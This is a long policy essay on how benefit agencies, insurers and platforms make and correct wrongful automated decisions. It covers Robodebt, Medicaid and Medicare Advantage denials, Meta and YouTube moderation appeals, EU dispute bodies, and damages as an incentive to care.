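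None of these deceptions is evidence that anyone wanted claimants to pay money they didn't owe. The officials were protecting the scheme's savings and, later, themselves. At the start, this looks like operator indifference, since the departments counted the expected savings and gave little thought to the effect on recipients. By 2017 it had become worse than indifference. An operator that lost nothing from its errors would have no reason to hide them, but by then admitting the problem would have meant ruined careers and refunds that grew with every month of wrongful debts.

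Some evidence counts against indifference. In early 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, made staff complete a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt, and DHS suspended averaging for several months for people who hadn't finished a review. The Royal Commission accepted that he partly wanted to improve the scheme, though it thought he also wanted to save face.

The errors eventually cost the government a great deal. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to run and wind back, a net loss of roughly A$565 million. Much of this bill arrived years after officials chose the method, so it gave them little reason to be careful in 2015.

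### Tax audits by post

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits many low-paid workers by letter. It asks people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low earners, to send documents showing, for instance, that a child lived with them for more than half the year. If they don't reply or don't send enough proof, the IRS disallows the credit.

Guyton, Leibel and colleagues studied these audits in *Tax Enforcement and Tax Policy* (2018). Most people audited lost the credit, usually because they had sent nothing or not enough. The next year, the people audited were less likely to claim the credit and less likely to file a tax return at all, and the drop in claims lasted for several years. Some of them had presumably never qualified, but others may have qualified and decided that claiming wasn't worth the risk of another audit.

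In 2004, the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, studied people who had asked the IRS to reopen such an audit. About 43% of them got money back, on average 96% of what they had first claimed. People who ask for a second look probably have better cases than those who don't, so 43% is not the error rate for all the audits. Still, many people who first lost the credit could prove they were entitled to it.

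The IRS has a better reason than DHS to ask the person for evidence. No employer or government database records where a child sleeps, and the family can often get a letter from a school or doctor fairly easily. But even when a family could supply a document, its failure to reply isn't good evidence of cheating, especially if the IRS's request was confusing or went to an old address.

### Five months for a Medicaid refusal

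Correcting a mistake in Michigan's Medicaid system can take months. Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, published in July 2026, describes the case of Marie Noon, a disabled woman who had returned to work and lost her private insurance. She applied in August 2025 and was refused in September. The state approved her in January 2026.

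Noon qualified under a programme for disabled people with jobs, which is supposed to count only half of some applicants' earnings. The state's notice described her as not disabled and used the wrong income formula. Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, said the state already had all the information it needed to see that she was disabled. When Noon called, staff knew nothing about the programme. Meanwhile, she paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines and agreed with her doctor to have fewer appointments.

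Complaints about a whole category of cases can also take months. In September 2024 a lobbyist for mental health services told a senior Michigan official that the system was moving disabled people into a plan that covers only family planning and sexual health. The state asked Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system, to make it consider every other kind of coverage first. The change took effect in January 2025. The state told reporters that it was "not to correct system errors".

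Nobody outside the state knows how common these mistakes are. Kolosova's organisation gets perhaps two or three calls a month about refusals under Noon's programme, but many people who are wrongly refused will never find a disability lawyer. Deloitte said it had found no fault that routinely denied coverage to disabled people, and Michigan said it knew of no widespread problem. The number of people enrolled through the disability category fell by 10% over about four years, which the state attributes to several causes, including renewals after the pandemic and moves to other coverage.

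Correction can be slower elsewhere. People in Tennessee sued in 2020 over a similar system, also built by Deloitte, and won a ruling in 2024. Route Fifty's *Florida’s Deloitte-run computer system cut off new moms entitled to Medicaid* (2024) reports that errors in such systems can take years to fix. The delay hurts an applicant more than the state, because the state pays nothing for her treatment until it corrects its mistake.

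### When banks had to disprove the customer's claim

An operator should be more careful if it has to prove its case than if the accused have to prove their innocence. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the computer security researcher Ross Anderson, offers some evidence for this by comparing how banks in different countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals.

In the United States, when a customer denied making a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without access to its records. Anderson reported that banks in those three countries became careless and later suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

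This is an informal comparison of four countries, and their banks differed in many other ways. Criminals may have found British machines easier to attack for reasons unrelated to the law. The fraud figures are also hard to compare, because a bank that blames the customer for a disputed withdrawal may not record it as fraud. Anderson didn't follow the same banks before and after a rule change, whereas researchers could follow tennis umpires before and after Hawk-Eye was introduced.

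The comparison counts against the claim that operators could never cope with the burden of proof, since American banks had to bear it and kept their cash machines running. It also suggests why spending alone is a poor measure of care. A bank that expects to win every dispute can spend heavily on security and still ignore customer complaints that might have helped it find weaknesses.

### Evidence and a hearing before the money stops

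The most direct remedy is to require good evidence before the operator acts. For Robodebt, DHS would have had to obtain payslips or bank records for the relevant fortnights, and could have dropped cases where that was too expensive. HMRC's redesigned child benefit checks partly meet this standard, since staff now look at payroll records and give notice before suspending anyone's payments.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which would shift burdens from the accused back to the agency. It recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows this. This pause would not help people who never reply. The Commission also recommended publishing the rules that the agency's automated systems apply and giving people a clear way to seek a review. It wanted to restore the six-year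 limit on recovering benefit debts, which Parliament had removed in 2016. A time limit is useful because old evidence disappears, and the accused person is usually the one who needs that evidence.

American law goes further for some benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it stops their payments. This gives the agency a reason to hold hearings quickly, because it has to keep paying ineligible people while they wait. If it could stop payments first, it would save money for every week that a hearing was late.

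Suppose an agency suspects 100 people who each receive £400 a month, and 60 of them are ineligible. If hearings take two months, paying everyone until then means paying £48,000 to ineligible people, which the agency may never recover. That is £1,200 for each of the 40 eligible people, so continued payment is worthwhile if losing two months' income would do each of them more than £1,200 of harm. If hearings take two weeks, the cost falls to £300 for each eligible person, although a shorter gap in income also does less harm.

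Justice Black, who dissented in *Goldberg*, expected agencies to respond to the ruling by investigating applicants more thoroughly before paying them anything. That would shift the delay to new applicants, who have no existing payments to rely on while they wait. Noon was in this position when she applied for Medicaid, so a hearing before termination would not have helped her get her medicines while she waited.

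The protection is also less certain when an agency demands old benefits back. *Code and Consequences*, by the law professor Gilman (2026), describes how a federal appeals court rejected claims against Michigan officials over the MiDAS fraud findings. The court reasoned that the officials had not violated clearly established rights, because the findings concerned the collection of earlier payments and did not end current benefits. Former recipients targeted by a scheme like Australia's might face the same difficulty in an American court.

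### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Six years after *Goldberg*, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a person is due:

- how much the decision matters to the person
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far a further safeguard would reduce it
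- the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would take

This is close to the formula for when a check is worth making, except that it counts the person's loss as well as the operator's. The result depends on numbers that a court may not have. In *Eldridge*, the reversal rates put forward ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that reached a later stage of appeal. The court thought disability benefits less urgent than welfare because they didn't depend on financial need. Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped.

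In a well-known criticism published the same year, the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that the test treats procedure as a means to accuracy and neglects its other purposes, such as dignity and equal treatment. A person might reasonably want to hear the accusation and answer it even if the answer wouldn't change the result. But replacing the formula with a broad appeal to dignity would give an agency little guidance on how many hearings to pay for.

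Hearings are also a slow way to fix a fault that affects thousands of people. Gilman cites Aziz Huq, who argues that a hearing officer reviewing one case is unlikely to find a flaw in the system's design or be able to correct it. Under Robodebt, tribunals set aside individual debts but DHS kept averaging incomes, which supports Huq's argument. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend the individual right to contest a decision, partly because it respects people's dignity. Gilman wants both hearings and design standards, which seems right. A ruling against averaging would have helped far more people if it had obliged DHS to stop averaging everyone else's income.

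### Reversing the presumption of fraud

Gilman argues that American benefit agencies start by suspecting fraud, when they should start by trying to support eligible people. A rule that requires the agency to prove fraud may not be enough to change this. She cites a Colorado study of food stamp fraud hearings, where the county was supposed to present clear and convincing evidence of intent. Judges accepted as little as the claimant's signature on a complicated 16-page application. About 67% of accused people in Colorado waived their right to a hearing, compared with a national average of 44.8%.

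Of her eight proposals, the one that most directly reverses the presumption would call an overpayment fraud only if a human adjudicator found that the person probably meant to deceive. She would also have a person make every decision about a possible overpayment, even when software flagged it. These rules would have prevented MiDAS from treating an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of dishonesty. Their value would still depend on whether the person deciding had evidence from outside the software.

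Several of the other proposals are meant to prevent mistakes. Agencies would simplify their forms, write benefit rules in a form that computers can apply consistently, and test systems before using them on claimants. They would also consult people who receive benefits. Gilman gives the example of software that treats many applications from one address as suspicious, when the address may be a homeless shelter or a large family's home. Agencies could find that error simply by talking to shelter staff.

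She would also set legal standards for accuracy, fairness and privacy that claimants could enforce, let agencies cancel contracts for systems that perform badly, and make agencies and vendors publish their error rates. Vendors would pay a penalty for each unfounded accusation. This would make wrongful accusations more expensive for vendors, but only when somebody got them overturned. In the example of 1,000 letters, a vendor would pay penalties for the 200 people who cleared themselves but not for the 300 who owed nothing and never replied. For the penalty to work properly, agencies would need to investigate some of the cases where people didn't reply.

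### The cost of waiting when the fraud is real

Defenders of quick action make the serious reply that fraud continues while the agency gathers evidence. During the pandemic, criminals used stolen identities and automated claims to take an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion from American unemployment programmes, or 11% to 15% of all the benefits paid. An agency is unlikely to recover money paid to a criminal under a false name, and the person whose identity was stolen may need the benefit too. Paying first and holding a hearing later would be a poor rule for such claims.

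This argument is strongest before the first payment, when the agency doesn't yet know whether the claimant exists. It is weaker for someone who has received benefits for years and whose identity is not in doubt, because the possible loss is a few more payments. It hardly applies to Robodebt, because DHS was pursuing benefits it had already paid. Taking another month to obtain payslips would not have led it to pay out any more money.

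The value of a delay also depends on how much fraud it catches. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration began checking claims made by telephone for fraud, after officials in the Trump administration's cost-cutting team alleged that 40% of such claims were fraudulent. The agency found two claims out of 110,000 with a high probability of fraud. If it held all 110,000 claims for three days, honest claimants waited a total of about 330,000 days. The checks may also have deterred some fraudsters or missed others. The agency later dropped the three-day delay but kept the checks.

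## Appeals and what reversal rates show: content moderation and health insurance

Someone who can't satisfy an operator before it acts may still be able to appeal afterwards. Appeals correct some wrongful rejections and also produce the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer overturns. A high reversal rate doesn't prove that most rejections are wrong, though critics often treat it as proof. Operators are also wrong to infer from how few people appeal that most of their decisions are right.

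### The range that appeals leave open

Let a be the share of rejections that people appeal, and r the share of those appeals that succeed. Assume for now that every reversal corrects a real error and that every rejection the reviewer upholds was right. Then a × r of all rejections were wrong and a × (1 − r) were right. Nobody has checked the rest. If all the unappealed rejections were right, the share of wrongful rejections is a × r. If they were all wrong, it is everything except the upheld ones. So the true share lies in this range:

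a × r ≤ share of rejections that were wrong ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)

If people appeal 10% of rejections and win 80% of those appeals, between 8% and 98% of all rejections were wrong. If they win only 20%, the range is 2% to 92%. The width of the range always equals the share of rejections that were not appealed, so a different reversal rate shifts the range, but only more appeals can narrow it.

People who appeal are rarely typical of everyone rejected, so the reversal rate r is not a reliable estimate of the share of all rejections that were wrong. Suppose an operator rejects 1,000 people, 300 of them wrongly. Of those 300, 80 appeal and win, and 20 of the other 700 appeal and lose. The appeal rate is 10% and the reversal rate is 80%, but only 30% of the rejections were wrong.

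Another operator could have the same appeals and be wrong about 900 people out of 1,000. That would require people with bad cases to appeal more readily than people with good ones, as might happen on a platform where spammers contest every removal and ordinary users give up. The opposite pattern is probably more common, because people often know whether they broke a rule. But the decision to appeal also depends on how much someone has lost, whether they understood the notice, and whether a doctor or lawyer will help them.

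The assumption about reviewers can also fail. A reviewer may reverse a decision because of a document the operator had never seen, or uphold a decision that was wrong. Either makes even the wide range above unreliable. Re-checking a random sample of decisions does not depend on who chooses to appeal, but it still needs a careful reviewer.

### Care denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. About 33 million of them get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. For expensive services such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, these insurers usually require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve the treatment in advance.

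Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. They approved 48.7 million in full and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%, in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. The data don't separate decisions made with software from those made without it.

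That comes to roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. Anywhere from 380,000 to 4 million denials could have been wrong. The range is just as wide for other sets of decisions in KFF's data:

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals reversed | Possible share of wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
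| Kaiser, one of those insurers, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 1% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. Many of those services have a history of unnecessary use, so one would expect more of its denials to be justified. Its low reversal rate fits that expectation but can't confirm it, because about 94% of the denials were never appealed.

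KFF also points out that an appeal may succeed because the first request lacked a necessary document. In that case, the insurer's original decision may have been reasonable, although the patient still had to wait. Prior authorisation can also save money. A scheme for non-emergency ambulance journeys saved traditional Medicare about $650 million over four years.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports the newest figures, which cover 2025. The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. These averages leave out smaller insurers and, for appeals, urgent requests, so their differences from earlier figures don't show that denials rose and reversals fell. KFF also weighted the averages by each insurer's number of members. Kaiser,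 which had few appeals and reversed only 40% of appealed denials, therefore lowers the average reversal rate more than it would if KFF had weighted by appeals.

Insurers now have to publish the percentage of appeals they reverse, but not how many they receive. Without the appeal rate, nobody can work out even the minimum share of denials that were wrong. An insurer that reports a 0% reversal rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

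A high reversal rate can also reflect a better appeals process. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Two other programmes have no such automatic step, and insurers there reversed a smaller share of appealed denials, 47% in privately managed Medicaid and 43% in the plans people buy through the federal insurance marketplace. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers review their denials more carefully on the first appeal. If so, ranking insurers by reversal rate would penalise those that correct their own errors.

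### How a low appeal rate makes wrongful denials cheap

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 patients a treatment that costs $1,000. If 11.5% of them appeal and every appeal succeeds, the insurer pays for 115 treatments. If each appeal costs $100 to handle, the insurer spends $126,500 in total. Approving all 1,000 patients at the start would have cost $1 million, so the wrongful denials save the insurer $873,500.

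W in the threshold formula is negative here, as it was for Michigan's unemployment agency. Having to pay for treatment after a successful appeal doesn't change that, because the insurer already owed the money and pays only for the few patients who appeal. Each reversal would have to cost the insurer about a further $7,600 to cancel the gain, or $900 if half the patients appealed.

Real insurers keep less than this, because some patients get sicker and need more expensive care, some doctors resubmit the request, and some customers leave. People with good cases may also appeal more often than average. But the operator usually designs the appeal form, the notice and the telephone queue, so it can influence how many people appeal. A harder process saves it money and leaves fewer reversals for critics to count. An insurer that expects few appeals also has little reason to spend longer on the first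 decision than Cigna's doctors did.

### From detection to appeal on Facebook and Instagram

Content moderation produces far more decisions than health insurance, and most of them matter less. At Meta, software scores posts as people publish them, and users report others. If a score is high enough, the system can remove the post without an employee looking at it. Less certain cases may go to a reviewer. When Meta removes a post, it notifies the user, sometimes adds a strike to the account, and restores the post if an appeal succeeds.

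When Meta required more certainty before removing posts in early 2025, removals, appeals and restorations all fell. Meta presented this as part of its progress in reducing mistakes, which it had estimated at one or two in every ten removals. Restorations would fall if accuracy improved, but they would also fall if Meta removed fewer posts and the same share of its removals were wrong.

Meta has better evidence about wrongful removals than its appeals provide, because it also checks samples of removed posts, including posts whose owners never appealed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label each sampled post as a violation or not. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. The labellers make mistakes, and the samples cover most enforcement but not all of it.

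Meta counts wrongful removals by estimating precision separately for different types of violation and multiplying each error rate by the corresponding number of removals, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). A single average would mostly reflect accuracy on spam, because Facebook removes hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement.

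*Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* (Nightingale) reports that Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, which is over 570,000 a day across the two platforms. Less than 13% of Instagram removals were mistaken at that time, and the share had fallen to about 8% by mid-2026. Wrongful removals doubled briefly in late 2025, which Meta attributed to a bug.

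Social Media Today called Meta's early claims of progress misleading because the company was also enforcing less, and pointed to a steep fall in its action against bullying. A higher threshold for enforcement usually raises precision and reduces the number of mistakes, but it can also let more violations through, and only a measure of missed cases can show how many.

Meta estimates how often users see posts that break its rules, a measure it calls prevalence. The rises in early 2025 were small, but violent and graphic content on Facebook reached 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, about three times its level at the end of 2024. Meta attributes the most recent increase to world events, and in 2025 it changed how its reviewers label samples, so the higher threshold may have had little to do with the rise. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% over the first half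 of 2026, after Meta used large language models to find posts it had been missing. Meta's overall precision stayed above 90%, which suggests that better models can reduce missed cases without many more wrongful removals.

### Disabled accounts

Meta's precision figures cover posts and other content but not disabled accounts, although losing an account usually does much more harm. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Oversight Board member McConnell writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. He accepts that many of these decisions are entirely legitimate, but says that others are inexplicable and that users often find the appeal process opaque, impractical or unavailable.

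Meta disables an account that collects too many strikes, and each strike lasts for a year. A user who doesn't contest one mistaken removal may therefore be closer to losing the account when the next one comes. Meta can also disable an account after a single violation that it considers egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. It applied a 95% certainty threshold to advertisers suspected of fraud, but it has published no error rate that would show how certain it is before it bans an ordinary user.

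In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them, many over accusations of child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a former London teacher, whom it calls Ryan, banned by Instagram in May over such an accusation. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then reviewed the case and confirmed the ban. Instagram restored his account at the end of July and apologised for the mistake. It banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him.

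Ryan's case would have counted as a correct decision in appeal statistics for June. A dress shop owner in the Netherlands got her account back, with its 5,000 followers, in the week the BBC asked Meta about it. Such cases don't show how often Meta is wrong, since people who contact a broadcaster are even less typical than people who appeal. Meta denied a wider problem with accounts, but it repeatedly reversed bans after the BBC raised them.

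The Oversight Board took its first case about a disabled account in 2026, at Meta's request, and received more than 750 public comments. Many commenters said that they couldn't appeal, never got an explanation, or suspected that software had also decided their appeal. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta's subscription service, which includes human support, and still got no useful help. Meta then disabled some of those new accounts, because it forbids banned users from opening new ones.

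In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's ban of an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board called for detailed reasons, a chance for users to explain their appeal in writing, and human review of difficult cases. It still has no general power to hear appeals about accounts.

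### Copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube's copyright system shows how little one can conclude from an appeal rate below 1%. Rights holders such as record labels give YouTube reference files of their work, and a system called Content ID searches other people's videos for matches. When there is a match, the rights holder can block the video or take its advertising revenue. The uploader may dispute the claim, but the rights holder decides the dispute first. If the rights holder doesn't respond within 30 days, YouTube releases the claim.

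YouTube published what happened to the claims made in the second half of 2023:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputed by the uploader | 4,180,335 (0.41%) |
| Disputes that succeeded | 2,775,188 (66%) |
| Failed disputes that the uploader appealed | 84,665 (6%) |
| All appeals, including those that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 97,175 (54%) |

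Uploaders eventually defeated about 2.87 million claims and lost or abandoned about 1.40 million challenges. If each defeated claim counts as an error, between 0.28% and 99.86% of all claims were wrong.

The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of that range, since many uploaders know they used someone else's song. But the low dispute rate isn't good evidence of accuracy, because a small creator may not think a few pounds of advertising revenue is worth a dispute with a record label. If an appeal fails, the rights holder can also have the video removed, which may lead to a copyright strike against the uploader. Only 6% of uploaders who lost a dispute appealed, but more than half of all appeals succeeded.

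Rights holders judge disputes over their own claims, so a successful challenge isn't an independent finding of error. A rights holder may release a valid claim through inattention, or reject a valid dispute because it has a stake in the outcome. YouTube says that it can't decide who owns a work or holds a licence, and that the two parties are usually best placed to settle this. Responding to similar figures for 2021, the digital rights group EFF said that creators lack the time and money to press YouTube for improvements and have no comparable platform to move to.

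The volume has since grown to 2.2 billion claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Uploaders disputed 0.54% of the automated claims, or about 12 million, and won over 65% of those disputes. They disputed 1.13% of manual claims, so automation isn't obviously less accurate, though the manual claims may have been harder cases. Van der Sar (2026), in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, reports that the total reached 2.5 billion in 2025 and that uploaders again won most disputes.

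### Outside review under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms that remove a post or suspend an account to give their reasons and tell the user how to challenge the decision. Except for small companies, platforms must also run a free internal complaints system that stays open to the user for at least six months. They must reverse unfounded decisions promptly, and they can't leave complaints entirely to software.

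Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. These bodies also hear complaints about posts that a platform refused to remove. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fee if it loses, and it can't normally recover the fee if it wins. The decision isn't binding, but the platform must engage with the process in good faith.

The fee makes each dispute cost the platform money, a cost an indifferent operator otherwise lacks, but the platform pays it whether its decision was right or wrong. It can save money by making fewer mistakes or by letting fewer users find out that the dispute bodies exist. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says platforms have made no progress in telling users about them. TikTok had said it expected to improve its notices by the end of 2025, but didn't answer when the centre followed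 up.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of nine certified bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 fell within its remit and had enough information to proceed. It made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average. It saw the disputed content in only 2,907 of these cases, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those 2,907.

| Subject of the dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
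|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the platform removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts the platform left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The other 7,378 decisions, or 72%, were default decisions. When a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour without judging who was right. Counting these as reversals would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%, but the higher rate would partly measure how often platforms failed to supply the content.

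The centre's default rule decides a dispute in the user's favour when the platform doesn't respond, whereas Robodebt treated recipients who didn't respond as owing a debt. The user gains little from a default win, because the platform can ignore it. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. In some cases platforms said they couldn't find the content, even though the user had supplied the agreed details. The 35% reversal rate for accounts therefore reflects which cases the platforms could or would document, and they may have found it easiest to document the cases where they were right.

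The figures for posts that platforms left up have their own selection problem, because civil society groups submitted many of these disputes and presumably chose clear examples. The centre agreed with digiQ, a Slovak group, in 84% of the cases it reviewed. So the 63% doesn't mean that platforms are wrong about most of the posts they leave up. The disputes did reveal a serious weakness in detecting Slovak hate speech, which an average for all languages could hide.

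A decision in the user's favour often has no effect. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three such groups, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Compliance seems to depend heavily on the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok ended up handling the content as the Berlin dispute body User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%, including cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. Users got the result they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta's platforms.

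Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and the dispute bodies have a financial interest in how they rule. Platforms pay their fees, but users choose which body to approach, so a body known for siding with users could attract more business. Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. The trust's money came from Meta, so the centre's criticism of Meta is harder to dismiss as hostility.

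YouTube's explanation in 2025 was that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for YouTube to share users' data with it, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two have since signed an agreement, and YouTube has started sending the centre content. The centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, stopped short of accusing the platforms of systematically breaking the law, Courthouse News reports. Regulators, platforms and dispute bodies are now discussing common standards for sharing evidence.

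### Judging the system instead of the case

The best defence of tolerating individual errors comes from evelyn douek, a law professor at Stanford. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she argues that a platform making millions of decisions can't avoid mistakes, so it should choose openly which mistakes it would rather make. A platform that tries to get every post right still makes that choice, but without telling anyone.

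*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) criticises reformers for picturing moderation as a series of small trials, each with a rule, a judge and a right of appeal. Most of what happens to users depends on earlier decisions about which detection tools to build, where to set thresholds and how many reviewers to hire for each language. An appeal comes too late to affect these decisions and helps only the person who brings it. The paper proposes that regulators examine the decisions directly, through published plans, audits and rules that separate the staff who enforce content policies from those who pursue growth or deal with governments.

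Appeals Centre Europe overturned about 300 removals in a year after seeing the posts. Meta wrongly removed nearly 53 million items in a single quarter, though that figure is worldwide. When Meta raised its thresholds for removing content and switched off faulty systems, it spared far more people than any dispute body could have helped, including people who would never have appealed.

Appeals also use money that could prevent errors. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000,000 posts a month and can pay either for an appeals team that restores 50,000 of them or for a better model that makes 10% fewer mistakes. The model would prevent 100,000 wrongful removals without anyone having to appeal. If the goal is to reduce the number of people wronged, the platform should buy the model.

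A related argument is that appeal rights favour people with resources. Appealing takes time, confidence and often help from someone who knows the rules. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case knew Meta employees, and the dress shop owner had help from the BBC. A system that relies on complaints will correct mistakes that affect people like them first. Better thresholds help everyone, including people who don't know how to complain.

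These are good reasons not to rely on appeals alone, but they don't justify abolishing them. Without a formal process, a journalist who knew people at Meta could still contact them, while a user with no connections would have no one to contact. A free appeal with a short form gives them more equal access. Operators can also spare people from having to request some reviews. When a Medicare Advantage patient's appeal fails, the insurer must send the case to outside review automatically. Most patients never reach that stage, though, so automatic review would protect many more of them if it began with the first denial.

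The case for accepting errors is also much stronger for a deleted post than for a denied hospital stay. Someone who loses one post can usually publish another. But Ryan lost his account and spent months fearing that the police would come to his door. Knowing that Meta was right nine times out of ten would not have comforted him. He wanted to know what he was accused of doing and to have someone reconsider the decision. An operator that accuses someone of something that serious owes them an answer, even if the same money would have prevented more mistakes elsewhere.

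Judging a system by its statistics also requires statistics that cover the relevant errors, and the operator often chooses which statistics to use. Meta's published precision excludes disabled accounts, and the official payment error rate for food assistance excludes eligible people whom a state refused. Complaints can reveal such gaps. HMRC learned of its wrongful child benefit suspensions from callers and MPs rather than from its own figures.

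Individual appeals and improvements to the system can work together. When YouTube removes a faulty reference file, it releases every claim based on that file, including those that nobody disputed. This is valuable because one bad file can affect thousands of videos. A news channel once submitted a reference file containing NASA's public footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used it, including NASA's own. Meta could treat a reversed ban the same way by finding the rule or model that caused it and rechecking the other accounts which that rule or model had disabled.

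## When courts make operators pay for wrongful decisions

A successful appeal may restore a benefit or an account, but it rarely compensates the person for harm suffered in the meantime. A court can make the operator pay for that harm, which gives the operator a financial reason to avoid such mistakes.

The benefit agency in the earlier threshold example loses only £10 from a wrongful refusal that does the claimant £500 of harm, so its threshold is about 1%. If every wronged claimant recovered £500 from the agency, the threshold would rise to 34%. If only one in 50 recovered the £500, the agency would pay an average of £10 in damages per wrongful refusal, and the threshold would rise only to 2%.

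### Why few victims recover anything

Most wrongful rejections cost the person rejected too little to justify a lawsuit, so lawyers often bring class actions, which combine many people's claims. Companies can block these by requiring customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. The US Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute about $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Justice Breyer, who dissented, asked what rational lawyer would take a case for the fees from so small a claim.

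Victims also have to know that they have a claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports little litigation over employers' AI tools, possibly in part because many applicants don't know when an employer uses them. Other victims face defendants with legal immunity. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most claims over the posts and accounts they remove. Public officials can often claim immunity too, as Michigan's did over MiDAS.

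Losing a case can also be expensive, because in Australia the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs. The law firm Gordon Legal brought the Robodebt class action for no fee unless it won, and promised to cover the government's costs if the case failed. According to Maurice Blackburn, another Australian law firm, the judge noted that commercial funding was unlikely to have been available. Hundreds of thousands of people therefore depended on Gordon Legal being willing to take the risk.

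### The damages multiplier

If some victims never recover anything, a court can make up the difference by awarding more to those who do. Let H be the harm to each victim, q the probability that a victim recovers, and D the damages. The operator pays an average of q × D for each wrongful decision. To make this equal the harm, a court needs

q × D = H, and therefore D = H ÷ q

If each wrongful decision causes £500 of harm and only one victim in 50 recovers damages, each award must be £25,000 (£500 ÷ 0.02) for the operator to pay for all the harm it causes. Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) uses this reasoning to argue that courts should ordinarily award more than the victim's loss only when the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

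The multiplier gives the operator the right incentive but compensates victims badly, since one gets £25,000 and the other 49 get nothing. The court must also know q, but nobody has counted the victims who never sued. If the operator makes its mistakes harder to discover and q falls to one in 100, damages of £25,000 cost it an average of only £250 per mistake.

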